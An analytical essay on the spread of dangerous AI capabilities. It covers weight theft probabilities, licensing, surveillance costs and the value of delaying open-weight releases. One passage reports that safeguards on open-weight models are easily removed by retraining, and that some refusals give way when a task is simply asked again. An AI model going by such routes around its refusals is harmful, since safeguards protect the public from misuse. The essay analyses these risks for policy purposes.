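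A developer can close a stolen account once it notices the misuse, but it can't recall leaked weights. The effect of a weight theft also depends on the thief. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, which adds one holder, whereas a thief who posts the weights online could add millions.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) think developers would need years of work to protect their models from the most capable attackers. They worry most about theft once AI can do AI research, because thieves could then use a stolen model to build better ones without hiring a large research team. Defenders would also lose some of the advantage of having the newest model. But the researchers accept that the spread of AI can strengthen defences and make power less concentrated, and they are unsure whether these benefits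 outweigh the risks.

The number of developers matters here as well. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 33% chance of losing its model to thieves. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

Suppose there were only one developer, and thieves who put all their effort into robbing it had a 50% chance of success. Having three developers would be riskier, even though each would be harder to rob, unless each had less than about a 21% chance of losing its model. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

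The thefts probably aren't independent. Developers use much of the same software and hire each other's staff, and an intelligence service skilled enough to rob one can probably rob the others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared flaw leads to thefts from all three developers, and the rest of each developer's 33% risk comes from separate causes. The chance of at least one theft is then about 53%. If the whole 33% risk came from a shared flaw (a common-cause failure), the chance of at least one theft would be 33%.

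But one theft can also make others less likely. A thief may stop after getting one copy, or the first break-in may lead the other developers to improve their security. If no two developers lose their models in the same period, the three 33% chances add up to 99%. So even if everyone agreed on the 33%, the chance of at least one theft could be anywhere from 33% to 99%.

### Safeguards on published weights

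Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note that people have already uploaded thousands of altered models to Hugging Face.

To make safeguards last, some researchers design models that resist retraining, while others try to erase dangerous knowledge so that there is nothing to unlock. Critics object that these methods either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to circumvent, according to Özcan and colleagues, who nonetheless think it is much too early to give up on them.

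This research had not produced lasting safeguards in the leading open-weight models by autumn 2026. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, asking again was enough to get it to comply. Kumari reports that Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities. The developers may not have tried the newer methods, so these results don't prove that durable safeguards are impossible.

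Erasing knowledge from a model seems more promising for biology than for hacking. Most users would hardly miss detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, though a determined user could try to restore it by retraining the model on scientific papers. The ability to find software flaws is harder to remove because, as Stamos pointed out, a model needs the same skill to write secure code.

Until better methods exist, a developer can judge a model as if its safeguards were already gone. OpenAI did something like this in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss. It retrained the model to do harmful tasks and concluded that the retrained model wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues consider this sensible but object that OpenAI set its own standard, without outside oversight.

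### What strict enforcement would cost

The least intrusive way to enforce restrictions would be to require a licence for training very large models. Kembery considers this practical at present because the huge data centres they need are hard to hide.

Toner's objection applies if the aim is to control a fixed capability. If the computing needed for that capability halves every 8.4 months, a licensing threshold has to fall as fast to keep covering it. After five years, the threshold would be less than 1% of its original level, and universities and small companies might need licences too. Large companies can pay for lawyers and inspections more easily than small ones, so licensing could also reduce competition. Kembery warns that excessive regulation could concentrate power in this way.

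A government could also limit open weights. In late July 2026 the White House suggested it might stop American companies from using Chinese models, as @IT reports, and start-ups objected. In the first week of that month, Chinese models accounted for 63% of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, up from 4.5% in early 2025. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all businesses, but many would have had to switch, often to something more expensive. Kimi K3 cost about half as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8.

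As Amodei objected, such a ban would do little against criminals. A ban on *publishing* weights could do more, but only if every country with a capable developer enforced it. China supports its open-weight developers with a state fund of about $8 billion. Even in the United States, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models didn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Limits on publication would also hinder safety research that needs access to model weights, including some of AISI's.

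Once a model's weights are public, the only way to restrict access is to control its users. At first, companies that rent out computing power could check the customers who use it to run the largest models. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reach the performance of leading models within a year. Once a capability can run on such a card, a government would have to know what people run at home to stop them from using it.

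That would come close to the surveillance Bostrom considers. At his estimate of $140 per person, monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. The number of innocent people wrongly flagged may be a bigger problem. Suppose the system identifies all of the roughly 8,000 people who, by Bostrom's guess, want to cause mass destruction, but also flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. About 800,000 innocent people would then be flagged, or 99% of everyone flagged.

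The weakest-link argument also applies to the governments running the system. If each of about 190 governments had a 1% chance a year of using it to crush its opponents, about two would do so each year on average. A country might accept these dangers if the alternative were Bostrom's hypothetical atomic bomb that is easy to make. The evidence on AI misuse so far doesn't establish a threat of that kind.

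### What a delay of a few months is worth

Suppose tighter enforcement lengthens the lag from six months to nine, as the higher forecast for Chinese models implies. The earlier estimates put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from biological weapons, with 100 million holders and no working safeguards, at 0.1% in the middle case and about 2% on average. Three more months without that risk would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.025 percentage points in the middle case and 0.5 on average. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the delay is worth $2.5 billion or $50 billion, respectively.

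If each of those 100 million people would have gained $100 from the model during the three months, the delay costs $10 billion plus enforcement. At that cost, it is worthwhile at 2% but not at 0.1%. Many users would lose less than $100 because they could use a closed service in the meantime, which makes the delay easier to justify.

This calculation assumes that the capability stays dangerous until a fixed date, when a defence is ready. If no defence ever arrives, the delay mostly postpones the danger. If defenders use the time well, as Toner hopes, the delay prevents more harm than calculated, because fewer attacks will succeed afterwards.

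Each additional month of delay is also likely to require stricter measures than the last. At first, a leading developer can delay the spread of a capability just by keeping its model weights private and secure. Later, governments may need to control chips, and eventually what people run on their computers at home. Delay therefore becomes harder to justify over time, and the later months make sense only for a capability so destructive that people would accept very intrusive controls.

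A developer that waits three months can still publish its weights, and by then it may know more about how attackers and defenders use similar models. If it publishes today and later learns that this was a mistake, it can't take the weights back.
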